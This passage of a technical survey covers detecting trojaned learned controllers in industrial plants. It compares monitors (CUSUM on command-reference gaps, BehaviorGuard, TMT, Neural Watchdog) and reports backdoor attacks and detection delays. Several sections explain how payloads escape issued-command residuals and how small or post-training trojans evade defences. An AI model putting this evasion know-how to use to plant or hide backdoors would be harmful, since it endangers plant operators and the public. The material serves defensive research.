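The noise w is independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1. A benign controller issues u = −0.5x, so normal operation follows x(t+1) = 0.4·x(t) + w(t). After the trigger, the payload adds 0.5 to every command. With one false alarm a year, the delay formula ln T / I gives these results:

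| Signal | Shift (standard deviations) | Information rate I | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual computed from the issued command | 0 | 0 | No detection |
| Commands alone, without the readings | 0.1 | 0.005 | 58 minutes |
| Residual computed from the reference command | 0.5 | 0.125 | 138 seconds |
| Command minus reference command, with a reference error of 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 35 seconds |

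The extra 0.5 appears in both the prediction and the plant, so the issued-command residual does not change. If the monitor instead predicts from the reference command, −0.5x, the prediction lacks the extra 0.5 and every residual shifts by that amount.

When the monitor compares the command with the reference, the plant's noise doesn't enter the comparison, and the only noise is the reference policy's error. In the table, this error is assumed to have a standard deviation of 0.5 and to be independent from one second to the next. The delay for the residual in the third row is based on a perfect reference, and would be about 173 seconds with the same error as in the fourth row. For any given reference, comparing commands detects the change sooner, because the residual contains the plant's noise as well as the reference error. The residual is useful mainly when the monitor cannot read the command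 that reaches the actuator.

The mean of x also drifts from 0 to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, which is 0.76 of its normal standard deviation. Successive readings are correlated, so the monitor has to subtract 0.4 times the previous reading from each new one. The result is the same as the residual computed from the reference command, and the delay is again 138 seconds. If the readings were independent, the shift in the mean would raise an alarm in 59 seconds.

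Overall statistics of the commands are much weaker evidence in this example. As x rises, the −0.5x part of the command falls and offsets most of the payload, so the average command settles at 0.083 instead of 0.5. Apart from a jump at the first triggered step, the commands shift by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so a monitor that uses only the commands takes about 100 times as long to detect the change as one that compares each command with a reference. A payload that ignores the readings, such as one that holds a valve fully open, would not be offset this way.

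Overall statistics have been more informative in games. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) scores how far each action's probability is from its average in clean runs, and reports that trojaned policies differ from clean ones even when no trigger is present. In the video game Breakout, the trojaned policies' scores were more spread out than those of clean policies. In a simulated sumo match between two agents, they were unusually concentrated, so a monitor should test for both increases and decreases in spread. A permanent difference like this is evidence that the controller contains a trojan, but not that the trigger has fired. If the plant's baseline comes from the trojaned controller, it already includes the difference, and the monitor will not detect it.

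The one-variable plant also suggests a way to distinguish a trojan from a load change. A load that pushes x up by 0.5 per step produces the same path of x as the payload. But the load shifts the issued-command residual without changing the difference between command and reference, while the payload does the opposite.

### Where the benign model comes from

A deterministic controller gives exactly one command for each reading. As a reference policy, it assigns probability 1 to that command and 0 to all others, so even a difference in the fourth decimal place would count as infinite evidence of an attack. There is no usable action density until the engineer adds a model of the reference error, for example

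u = û(y) + e

where û(y) is the reference command and e is Gaussian with standard deviation s. If the payload adds δ to the command, the information rate is δ²/(2s²), so halving the reference error quadruples it. Russo and Proutiere's example of a linear plant also has a deterministic controller, and the density that their likelihood ratio requires comes from the plant's noise.

The reference can be an older PID loop, an independently trained policy, or a model fitted to the controller's own commands during trigger-free operation. The fitted model can serve as a reference even though the network itself cannot, because it is fitted to records that contain no example of the payload. However, it must extrapolate to conditions missing from those records, and a trigger may well be such a condition. If the reference error in the one-variable plant is 0.5 in ordinary operation but 2 near the trigger,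 and the test allows for the larger error, the detection delay rises from 35 seconds to about nine minutes.

A defender can also model the controller and the plant together. Choi, Lee and colleagues did this for drones and ground rovers in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (2018). They fitted equations to records of test missions, using the target angle as the input instead of the motor command. The equations therefore predict what the vehicle does under its normal controller, as 0.4·x(t) does for the one-variable plant. Their monitor adds up the prediction errors over a window so that a gust of wind doesn't cause an alarm. On 11 vehicles, it detected false sensor signals, false actuator signals and corrupted control parameters, with no false alarms in normal operation. Of these, corrupted parameters are the most similar to a trojan because they change the controller's own rule.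 The method needs records of trigger-free missions but doesn't need a clean copy of the controller.

### Evidence in the reading

Harmful commands do not always look unusual. A robot has to open its gripper at the end of a task, but the same command a few seconds early may drop a knife. *TMT* (2026) addresses this problem in vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its detector has two parts, and neither uses the commands. One checks whether the input, in the form that enters the network, resembles the inputs from benign runs. The other predicts how the signal changes between two adjacent layers of the network and measures the error.

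The researchers trained the detector on benign runs of three simulated tasks and tested it on different tasks. It caught 100% of triggered runs when the trigger was a white patch, 83% when it was a particular box placed in the scene, and 74% when it was a red dot combined with the word "carefully". The false alarm rates on benign runs were 0.6%, 8.6% and 0% respectively. At 8.6%, about one benign run in 12 raises a false alarm, which is far too many for a plant that operates continuously.

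The network computes its internal signals from the input, so they cannot contain information that the input lacks, but they can make the trigger easier to detect because training has tuned the network to respond to it. For the box and the red dot, the input check caught more attacks on familiar tasks, and the layer check caught more on unfamiliar ones. The layer check might therefore help when a plant moves to new operating conditions, but only if the defender has access to the network's internals. All three triggers involved things that do not belong in the scene, and a trigger made of ordinary process values would presumably be harder to recognise.

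### Traces of a falsified reading

If an attacker triggers the trojan in the one-variable plant by adding 3 to a single reading, the issued-command residual is 3 standard deviations too high at that reading and 2.7 too low at the next, accurate one. A test designed for this exact pattern would gain about 8 units of evidence on average, less than half of the 17.3 needed to limit false alarms to one a year. If the controller has no memory, the payload ends when the false reading does, so the attacker has to keep falsifying the sensor. After the first false reading, the residual stays 0.3 standard deviations too high because each prediction starts from a false value. A well-matched test would then raise an alarm after about five minutes.

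The controller's command remains informative throughout. A reference policy that receives the same false reading gives the benign response, and the payload still differs from that response, because the attacker would not need a trojan if the benign response were harmful.

Attackers may also control only some of the sensors. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested this on a physical TurtleBot3 robot that steers by camera and LiDAR, a laser distance sensor. The attacker could place a small printed patch on the floor but could not influence the LiDAR. Three earlier attacks, which trained the trojan on a fixed trigger, succeeded in 21% to 57% of trials. According to Huang and colleagues, this is because the same patch coincides with different LiDAR readings each time. When they trained the trojan on a range of patch designs instead, it succeeded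 in 83.5% of trials. Without the patch, the robot still reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a policy without the trojan.

Partial control therefore makes an attack harder to build but does not prevent it. The defender benefits when the untouched sensors measure something related to the false reading. In Urbina and colleagues' water-treatment testbed, which had no trojan, a false level reading dropped instantly from 0.5 to 0.1 metres. The drop contradicted the flows into and out of the tank, and the residual rose far above its limit. The printed patch causes no such contradiction, because the camera correctly reports a real object and a flat patch on the floor does not affect a laser scan of the surroundings. The equivalent in a plant would be an input that only one instrument measures and no balance equation can check.

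### Traces of a rare state and of a disturbance

In *Stop-and-Go* (2020), a study of simulated traffic, the trigger is a combination of vehicle positions and speeds that makes the trojaned controller of an automated car accelerate or brake at the wrong time. The sensor readings are all accurate, so checking them against each other does not reveal the trigger. Each value can also be ordinary even though the combination is rare. Yu and colleagues distinguish such instant triggers from sequential ones, which take several steps to complete, such as four particular actions in a row. A monitor that examines each reading separately can miss a sequential trigger.

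The evidence for a trigger of this type comes from comparing the commands with a reference, from the later path of the plant, and from the rarity of the state itself. Rarity is weak evidence, because plants also reach new states when feedstock, equipment or weather changes. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design from earlier work, in which the policy behaves normally in every state the system would usually visit, and the attacker manipulates its observations to steer it into other states. Rarity is a stronger sign of that kind of trigger.

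Wei and colleagues' own trigger is a small disturbance of the dynamics, such as a slightly desynchronised motor. It changes the probability of each possible next state by at most a small amount d, and they argue that a defender with limited data could not distinguish the disturbed system from the normal one. The disturbance does affect the issued-command residual, so this trigger does not fall in the second blind spot. Their policy only has to be close to optimal without the trigger, so it may differ slightly from a reference policy at all times, and the monitor may treat that difference as ordinary reference error.

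For a given d, how visible the disturbance is depends on how likely the affected outcome was to begin with. Suppose d = 0.05 and there is one transition per second. If the attacker raises an outcome's probability from 50% to 55%, the information rate is 0.005, and a test with one false alarm a year needs about 58 minutes to detect the change. If the attacker raises it from 0.1% to 5.1%, the rate is about 0.15 and the same test needs less than two minutes. An attacker is therefore harder to detect when making common outcomes slightly more likely than when doing the same to rare ones.

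## Detectors that watch the controller's actions

Most defences against trojaned policies are designed to reconstruct the trigger or filter it out of the input. BehaviorGuard, built by Yu and colleagues, instead monitors the probabilities that the running policy assigns to its actions. It is the closest published detector to what a plant would need, but it has been tested only in video games and simulated multi-agent tasks.

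### How BehaviorGuard works

At each step t, the policy gives each of its K possible actions a probability p(t,k). Runs believed to be trigger-free supply the mean μ(k) and standard deviation σ(k) of each probability. The drift score adds up the squared deviations over all K actions:

D(t) = ½ · Σₖ [ (p(t,k) − μ(k)) / σ(k) ]²

Each squared term averages 1 in the baseline runs, so D averages 2 for a policy with four actions. Apart from the factor of one half, D has the same form as the chi-squared statistic that engineers use on residuals, and neither accumulates evidence over time.

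BehaviorGuard uses D in two ways. The first is to assess a whole run after it has finished. It computes the average of D and a tail statistic, the share of steps where D takes a rare value. To define "rare", it places a small Gaussian bump on every observed score and sums the bumps into a smooth density curve. A score is rare if the density there is lower than at 95% of the baseline scores. BehaviorGuard standardises the average and the tail statistic against trigger-free runs, adds them, and divides by √2. It flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile of trigger-free runs, so it also flags about one trigger-free run in 20.

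The second job is to replace actions during the run. The limit for this is the 95th percentile of D itself. Whenever the last five scores are all above the limit, BehaviorGuard replaces the current action with a probability of one half. The replacement is the most typical action at the same step number in trigger-free runs. If a run outlasts the recorded sequence, the lookup restarts from the beginning.

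Under this rule, at least four harmful actions go through before the first possible replacement, and about half of them go through afterwards. The wait can be much longer, because a single score below the limit restarts the count. If each step after the trigger exceeds the limit independently with probability q, the average wait for five in a row is

(1 − q⁵) / ((1 − q)·q⁵)

steps, or about 7 steps for q = 0.9, 62 for q = 0.5 and nearly 590 for q = 0.3. Yu and colleagues tried other window lengths and found that short ones cause premature corrections while long ones delay the response. They do not report a detection delay for any setting.

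### What the tests measured

The tests covered four Atari games, three competitive tasks for two simulated agents, and cooperative tasks with teams trained by two methods, QMIX and COMA. The table gives average scores for the games and winning rates for the other tasks:

| Task | No trigger | Trigger, no guard | Trigger, guard on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 |
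| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Run-to-Goal | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |
| Cooperative, QMIX | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% |
| Cooperative, COMA | 95.1% | 35.7% | 94.2% |

BehaviorGuard restored nearly all the lost performance and did no noticeable harm when there was no trigger. It also worked against sequential triggers and against attacks that keep the rewards looking normal during training. The defences BIRD and SHINE, which reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy, recovered less performance in those cases. BehaviorGuard was less consistent against untargeted attacks, whose harmful actions follow no fixed pattern.

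Calibration on 1,000 runs took 19 minutes. Another 1,000 runs took 16 minutes with the guard and just under 14 without it. SHINE took almost seven hours in total. For a plant controller that issues one command per second or per minute, the guard's extra computation is negligible.

Yu and colleagues measure detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen triggered run scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. BehaviorGuard's AUC was above 0.90 in all four Atari games. Yu and colleagues describe these results both as recognising trigger activations and as separating clean policies from trojaned ones, but these are different tasks. If a trojaned policy's actions are always slightly odd, a detector could tell it from a clean policy without detecting when the trigger fires.

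The competitive tasks are more informative for a plant, because an opponent's change of tactics harmlessly alters the agent's actions, much as a load change alters a controller's. With the drift score and tail statistic alone, the detector caught only 45% to 52% of triggered runs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Yu and colleagues added a third statistic, which measures how quickly the density of the drift scores changes from step to step. That raised detection to between 88% and 92%, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98.

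### What goes wrong in a plant

BehaviorGuard's baseline is one mean and one standard deviation per action, regardless of the state of the game. The score above needs a finite list of actions, but ½((u − μ)/σ)² is a natural equivalent for a continuous command. In the one-variable plant from the previous section, the controller issues u = −0.5x and the payload adds 0.5 to every command. A harmless load that pushes x up by 0.5 per step shifts the average command by 0.76 standard deviations, because the controller correctly compensates for it. The payload shifts the average by only 0.15 standard deviations. The share of steps that score above the 95th-percentile limit therefore rises from 5% to 11.9% under the load, and to 5.3% under the attack.

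Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline may need recalibrating when conditions change. A plant's conditions change all the time, and recalibrating after every load change would risk including the payload in the new baseline.

The replacement actions are a more serious problem. Atari games start from nearly the same screen each time, so an action that was right at step 300 of one run may be roughly right at step 300 of another. A plant that operates continuously has no common starting point from which to count steps. If the guard replaced every command in the one-variable plant with the average recorded command, which is zero, nothing would correct x. Its standard deviation would rise from 1.09 to 2.29, and the load change would push its average to 5 instead of 0.83. A process that is unstable without feedback, such as some exothermic reactors, could run away. Replacing only half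 the commands would preserve some feedback, but during an attack the other half would come from the payload.

Two older detectors use more context in the comparison. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) describes AD³, which learns how likely each action is given the previous one and compares these probabilities with those in the current episode. The paper tests AD³ on falsified inputs in Atari games, not on trojans. But conditioning on the last action does not solve the load problem. In the one-variable plant, after each command is corrected for the previous one, the load change still shifts the result by half a standard deviation, and the payload shifts it by a tenth. An attacker can also evade AD³ by interfering less often, according to the paper.

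The other detector, in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017), predicts the next input from earlier ones. It runs the policy on both the predicted and the actual input and raises an alarm if the two action distributions differ too much. It was also designed for falsified inputs, but it suggests how a trojaned network might still serve as its own reference. If an attacker falsifies a reading to fire the trigger, the predicted reading does not contain the trigger, so the network gives a benign command for the prediction and a harmful one for the actual reading. The difference may disappear once the predictions depend on falsified readings. It may never appear if the trigger is a real plant state, because a good model would predict that state and the network would give the harmful command for both inputs.

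### CUSUM on the gap between command and reference

A plant needs a score that compares each command with the one a benign controller would give for the same reading. The detector described here is constructed from the theory of sequential tests, and nobody appears to have tested it on a trojaned controller.

At each step, the monitor computes the difference between the issued command and the reference command for the same reading, e(t) = u(t) − û(y(t)). In trigger-free operation, e varies around zero with standard deviation s. If the engineer designs the test for a payload that adds δ, and the errors are Gaussian and independent, the log-likelihood ratio is

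z(t) = δ·(e(t) − δ/2) / s²

and it enters the CUSUM recursion for S. If s is larger in some operating conditions than in others, the monitor uses the value for the current reading. A second sum with the sign of e reversed covers payloads that lower the command.

The table follows six steps in the one-variable plant, with δ = 0.5 and s = 0.5. The trigger fires before the fourth step.

| Reading | Reference command | Issued command | Difference e | z | S |
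|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

The controller issues the command −0.1 twice. The command is close to the reference and lowers the sum when the reading is 0.4, but it is evidence of an attack when the reading is 1.4. A score based on commands alone would be the same in both cases.

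When set to allow one false alarm a year, this test detects the payload in about 35 seconds. BehaviorGuard's five-in-a-row rule, applied to the same difference e with a 95th-percentile limit, would take about two hours and 20 minutes on average and raise more false alarms. Most of the improvement over that rule therefore comes from accumulating evidence, but accumulation helps only if the reference follows the plant state.

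For a policy that chooses among discrete actions at random, the score is ln(π₁(a | y) / π₀(a | y)), where π₀ is the reference policy and π₁ is a model of the payload. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses this ratio for players in a game who may have stopped following an expected policy. It bounds the average detection time by

(ln b + C) / KL

where b is the alarm threshold for the product of the ratios, C is a constant, and KL is the information rate averaged over the states that occur. This has the same form as the CUSUM delay formula. The test accumulates evidence from the first round, so a plant monitor would have to add Page's reset. When the deviation is unknown, the paper averages the likelihood ratio over a range of plausible deviations. For a valve, that range could include fully open, fully closed, a constant offset in either direction,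 and a frozen position.

The delay also depends on the state in which the trigger fires. Younesi and colleagues attacked a network trained to imitate a simple formula, which could itself serve as the reference policy. The formula sets the forward speed to 0.2 times the remaining distance per second, which gives 2 cm/s at ten centimetres from the charging station. At that point, the accelerating payload multiplies the speed by ten, adding 18 cm/s, while the freezing payload removes only 2 cm/s. If the network's normal differences from the formula had a standard deviation of about 2 cm/s, acceleration would be a shift of nine standard deviations, enough for an alarm at the first triggered step, and freezing would be a shift of one.

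The frozen robot also shows the main weakness of this construction. Once the robot stops, the input to the network and the formula no longer changes, so their disagreement stays constant and further steps add no evidence. A plant in steady operation has the same problem, because the reference error depends on the readings and changes slowly when they do. A CUSUM that assumes independent errors would then treat a small, harmless disagreement as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence and eventually raise an alarm.

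The usual correction is to subtract the part of each error that the previous one predicts. If successive errors have correlation φ, this leaves an information rate of

I = (δ² / 2s²) · (1 − φ) / (1 + φ)

For φ = 0.9, the second factor is 1/19. If the payload builds up gradually, the 35-second delay becomes about 11 minutes, measured from when the payload reaches full size. A payload that starts abruptly also produces a jump at the first triggered step, which shortens the delay to about nine minutes. At φ = 0.99, the jump alone triggers an alarm in a test designed to detect it, while detecting the gradual payload takes almost two hours. A smooth reference error therefore makes slow attacks much harder to detect, though it makes sudden ones easier.

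The reference policy could also take over from the controller after an alarm. Its commands respond to current readings, unlike BehaviorGuard's recorded actions, so the plant stays under feedback control. But the policy has to be good enough to run the plant, and it may be least accurate in the state that set off the trigger.

### Monitors inside the network

A defender with access to the controller's internals can watch for signs of the trigger before the command is computed. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tried this with an agent that crosses a small grid while avoiding lava. Their trigger used only ordinary parts of the scene: extra lava squares that lined up with the main barrier to form a cross. The trojaned agent walked into the lava when the cross was present, but otherwise reached its goal about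 95% of the time, as often as a clean agent.

*Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vyas, 2025) describes a detector called Neural Watchdog. The researchers recorded the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 trigger-free episodes and set a normal range for each neuron, for example from its 2nd to its 98th percentile. The detector counts activations outside these ranges and flags an episode if the count exceeds a threshold. The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and flagged 3% of clean ones. The highest AUC across all versions was 0.98.

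The ranges come only from clean episodes, but the researchers chose the best result from nine sets of ranges and 80 thresholds by comparing performance on triggered episodes, which a defender who had never seen the trigger could not do. The detector also judges whole episodes, and the researchers do not report a detection delay. Vyas acknowledges that the tests used a single environment and suggests studying how the activity evolves over time. A simple way to do this would be to run a CUSUM on the number of out-of-range neurons at each step. With ranges from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, 64 neurons produce on average 2.6 out-of-range values per step in normal operation, so the CUSUM's allowance would have to be higher than 2.6.

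Monitoring during operation has become more important because trojans can now enter a policy after training. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2026) presents InfrectroRL, an attack that alters a finished policy without using any training, validation or test data. It evaded two leading defences, which the thesis identifies as BIRD and SHINE. Another attack in the paper, TrojanentRL, corrupts a software component used in training, and the backdoor survives full retraining of the model. The tests covered six Atari environments.

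InfrectroRL may also weaken one of BehaviorGuard's assumptions. Yu and colleagues argue that a trojaned policy behaves slightly differently even without the trigger, because training has to serve two conflicting goals. An attack that adds a separate path to a trained network need not create that conflict. BehaviorGuard could then have no evidence for its verdict on whole runs until the trigger fires and the payload changes the commands. But a clean policy existed before the tampering, so an operator who kept a verified copy can use it as an almost perfect reference. The same applies to a third attack in Vyas's thesis, which flips bits in the memory that holds the weights of a cleanly trained agent.

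Another approach is to find the trigger before the attacker uses it. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for sequences of an opponent's actions that make a trojaned agent perform badly, then plans the agent's own actions to avoid the damage. This requires many trial runs, which for a plant would have to be done in a simulator. That simulator could not be the one that introduced the trojan, and the search would find only triggers that the simulator can reproduce.

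### Robot policies on unfamiliar tasks

*TMT*, the October 2026 detector for robot policies, is the most thoroughly tested method so far for monitoring inside a network, and it reports detection delays. It has one check on the input as it enters the network and another on how the signal changes between two adjacent layers. The researchers calibrated it on benign runs of three tasks and tested it on seven others. They compared it with ten existing methods, most of which they had to adapt from image recognition, language models or the detection of robot failures. The table shows the results for TMT and four of these methods on the seven test tasks. Delay is measured in policy queries, each of which produces a short series of robot movements.

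| Detector | Trigger | AUC | Triggered runs caught | Benign runs flagged | Mean delay (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | White patch | 1.000 | 100% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TMT | Box in the scene | 0.983 | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.28 |
| TMT | Red dot and "carefully" | 1.000 | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 |
| STRIP | Box in the scene | 0.940 | 4.0% | 0% | 14.0 |
| DUP-MS | Box in the scene | 0.841 | 4.9% | 0% | 13.7 |
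| Deep SVDD | Box in the scene | 0.336 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 0 |
| FIPER | Red dot and "carefully" | 0.955 | 26.0% | 0% | 49.0 |

STRIP, which checks how the policy responds to perturbed inputs, ranked triggered runs above benign ones 94% of the time (an AUC of 0.94), but caught only one triggered run in 25. AUC depends only on the ranking, whereas an alarm depends on a threshold the defender must set in advance. If the threshold is set on familiar tasks and all scores are lower on unfamiliar ones, most triggered runs stay below it while still ranking above the benign runs. TMT has the same problem with the red dot. Its AUC of 1.000 means that some threshold would have separated the runs almost perfectly, but the one in use missed more than a quarter of the attacks.

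On a physical robot arm, DUP-MS, which measures statistical distances between network signals, made the opposite error. It flagged two-thirds of the benign runs despite an AUC of 1.000. In the same test, TMT flagged every triggered run and no benign ones, but 30 runs for each of two tasks are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few per cent for TMT.

For a plant, the equivalent of an unfamiliar task is a new grade of product or a feed rate outside the recorded range. A high AUC is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in those conditions. The useful figures are the detection rate and the mean time to false alarm, both measured at the same threshold, fixed beforehand.

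The mean delays also need care, because they include only the triggered runs in which the detector raised an alarm. For the box trigger, TMT's mean delay of 0.28 queries leaves out the 16.6% of runs that it missed. Some other methods in the comparison took about 60 queries to raise an alarm. If each missed run counted as 60 queries, TMT's mean delay would be about 10 queries for the box and 20 for the red dot.

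TMT's own results confirm that missing the difficult attacks can lower a detector's reported mean delay. On familiar tasks with the box trigger, the layer check alone caught 88.8% of triggered runs with a mean delay of 1.71 queries, while the full detector caught 95.4% with a mean delay of 3.12. The full detector raises an alarm as soon as either check does, so it can never be slower than the layer check on the same run. Its mean delay is longer because it includes slow detections in runs that the layer check missed.

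Deep SVDD, which measures how far a signal lies from the centre of the benign data, is an extreme case. Its delay on the box trigger was zero, but it flagged 42.9% of both benign and triggered runs. That is three-sevenths, so it probably flagged every run of three of the seven unfamiliar tasks, with or without the trigger. The delay would then be zero because the alarm was already on when the trigger appeared. Lorden's criterion avoids both distortions because it limits false alarms and counts the waiting time for every change.

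TMT also needs an earlier incident to set up its layer check. The input check must first flag a suspicious run on a familiar task, and the detector then uses the signals from that run to choose which pair of layers to monitor. On unfamiliar tasks, the input check alone caught every run with the white patch, but only 0.6% of those with the box and 15.2% of those with the red dot. TMT's results for the box and the red dot therefore describe its performance after it has flagged one attack. At a plant, the first activation may be the one that does the damage. The input check might well catch it under familiar conditions, since its detection rates on familiar tasks were 95% to 100%, but could easily miss it under unfamiliar ones.

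Monitors of this kind can also miss trojans that sit outside the network. In the attack by Younesi and colleagues, the main network's internal signals stay normal because the added network runs in parallel and the trigger is an ordinary position. Comparing the final wheel command with a reference would still detect the attack, without access to the network's internals.

### Plants, grids and buildings

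Nobody appears to have published a test of these detectors on a trojaned controller of a plant, power grid or building. The closest work is *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which studies an attack that falsifies the readings sent to learned controllers of electricity use in a power system. These controllers contain no trojan. With the same training method, the attack worsened electricity consumption about four times as much when the controller issued continuous commands as when it chose from a fixed list, which is a concern for controllers that drive valves.

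The detection test measures how far apart the distributions of two batches of readings are. It distinguished some attacks from normal data. When the attacker kept the falsifications small enough, the test could not tell the false readings from real ones, but the attack also did less harm. Changes from one reading to the next might still reveal such an attack. Because the test works on batches and not step by step, it does not measure how soon a monitor would raise an alarm.

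## Detectors that watch the plant's response

A monitor that compares commands has to read what reaches the actuator, and it needs a reference policy good enough to compare with. Most research on industrial security instead predicts how the plant should respond and tests the difference between the prediction and the sensor readings. This approach is older and has been tested in far more experiments. However, nearly all of this work assumes that the controller has not been compromised. If the prediction starts from the issued command, any payload the network itself computes affects both the prediction and the plant's response, so it cancels out of the difference. Whether a result carries over to a trojan therefore depends on what the attacker falsified in the experiment.

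### From prediction to alarm

The usual predictor is a Kalman filter, which combines a linear model of the plant with the latest readings. It keeps an estimate x̂ of the plant's state and updates it at every step:

x̂(t+1) = F·x̂(t) + G·u(t) + L·r(t), with r(t) = y(t) − C·x̂(t)

F describes how the state changes without any command, G how commands change it, and C which parts of it the sensors measure. L sets how strongly the filter corrects its estimate in response to the residual r. If the model is right, successive residuals are independent even though successive readings are not, so a CUSUM on the residuals avoids the false alarms that correlation causes in a CUSUM on raw readings.

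With several sensors, the monitor combines the residuals into the chi-squared statistic,

z(t) = r(t)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ r(t)

where Σ is the covariance of the residuals in normal operation. For m sensors, z averages m when nothing is wrong. CUSUM then accumulates z minus an allowance b:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − b)

It raises an alarm when S passes a threshold τ, and S returns to zero.

In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) accumulate z instead of a log-likelihood ratio because an attacker can produce any sequence of residuals, so the defender has no probability density for operation under attack. Accumulating z makes detection slower.

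### Choosing the allowance and the threshold

Murguia and Ruths prove that S stays bounded on average in normal operation if b is larger than m, the number of sensors. In their simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors, S stayed low when b was 105% of m and grew without limit when b was 95% of m.

The threshold then follows from the false-alarm rate the operators will accept. Murguia and Ruths use a method from 1972 that treats S as a Markov chain:

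1. Divide the range from 0 to τ into N small intervals, and treat everything above τ as a final state that the chain cannot leave.
2. Compute the probability of moving from each interval to every other one. In normal operation z follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, so these probabilities are known.
3. Collect the probabilities of moves that stay below τ in a matrix R, and solve (I − R)·μ = 1, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. The first entry of μ is the average number of steps from S = 0 to a false alarm.
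4. Raise or lower τ and repeat until this average is the one wanted.

For a target of one false alarm in 50 samples (2%), an allowance of 6 required a threshold of 4.1, and an allowance of 3.15 required a threshold of 12.3. The false-alarm rates in simulation were 2.02% and 1.96%. A plant that samples every second needs a rate about 600,000 times lower to have one false alarm a year. The method still applies, and the argument behind the ln T rule gives a threshold of about 43 for an allowance of 6. But the result then depends on residuals so large that almost none occur in the records, and real residuals may not follow a Gaussian curve that far out.

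The allowance b also determines which attacks the test can detect quickly. If one sensor's residual shifts by k standard deviations, the average of z rises from m to m + k². With three sensors and b = 6, the sum climbs on average only if k is above √3, or about 1.7. A shift of one standard deviation would go unnoticed for many hours. Moving b closer to m helps, but in a combined score, noise from all the sensors still hides much of the evidence of a shift in one. The alternative is to run two ordinary CUSUMs for each sensor, one for upward shifts and one for downward, with a threshold high enough to offset the extra false alarms from running many tests at once. The table compares the two designs for a shift of one standard deviation in one sensor, with one sample per second and one false alarm a year. Its figures are theoretical and assume independent Gaussian residuals and the best allowance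 for this shift.

| Sensors | Best allowance for the combined score | Delay, combined score | Delay, separate sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 113 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 3 | 3.45 | 4 minutes | 38 seconds |
| 58 | 58.5 | 68 minutes | 44 seconds |

Separate sums are therefore the better default for a plant with many instruments, at least when the harm first appears in a few of them. The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) lists the two-sided sum among the standard residual tests, along with the chi-squared test and several moving averages. The review's formula for the two-sided sum needs correcting before use, because it requires the smaller of the two sums to pass the threshold, and a steady shift raises only the larger.

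### Making the residual respond to a payload

Murguia and Ruths study attacks that falsify sensors. Their filter takes the issued command u as its input, so it has the blind spot described earlier for payloads. If the filter took the reference command instead, the residual would respond to these payloads.

How well this works depends on how far one command moves the plant within one sample. In the reactor model, raising the inlet-concentration command by one unit changes the next concentration by only 0.046, while the random disturbances have a standard deviation of 1. The payload would have to change the command by about 22 units to shift the residual by one standard deviation. Murguia and Ruths added those disturbances to make the simulation harder, so a real reactor could well have smaller ones. Even so, a slow plant with large disturbances gives weak evidence per sample.

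### The Tennessee Eastman experiments

*Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) brought CUSUM into process security with experiments on a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have long used as a test case. Two gases, A and C, react in a 122-cubic-metre vessel to form a liquid product, D. Four conventional control loops hold production at 100 kmol per hour and keep the pressure near 2,700 kPa. The plant is unsafe above 3,000 kPa.

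The attacker in these experiments falsifies sensor readings but does not modify the controllers. Attacks on the production and composition readings never made the plant unsafe. Making the pressure reading too low could make it unsafe, because the controller then closed the purge valve to raise a pressure that was already high enough.

The detector predicts each reading with a linear model of the plant and keeps a separate sum for each of three sensors. Each sum adds the absolute residual minus an allowance. To set the allowances, Cárdenas and colleagues ran 10,000 attack-free simulations of 40 hours each, took the average absolute residual and rounded it up slightly. They then measured how long the detector took when a reading was too low by a fixed percentage:

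| Reading | Allowance | Threshold | Delay, reading 10% low | Delay, reading 50% low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production rate (kmol/h) | 0.065 | 50 | 0.5 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Pressure (kPa) | 4.1 | 10,000 | about 3.6 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Gas A in the purge (mol%) | 0.042 | 200 | about 4 hours | about 0.8 hours |

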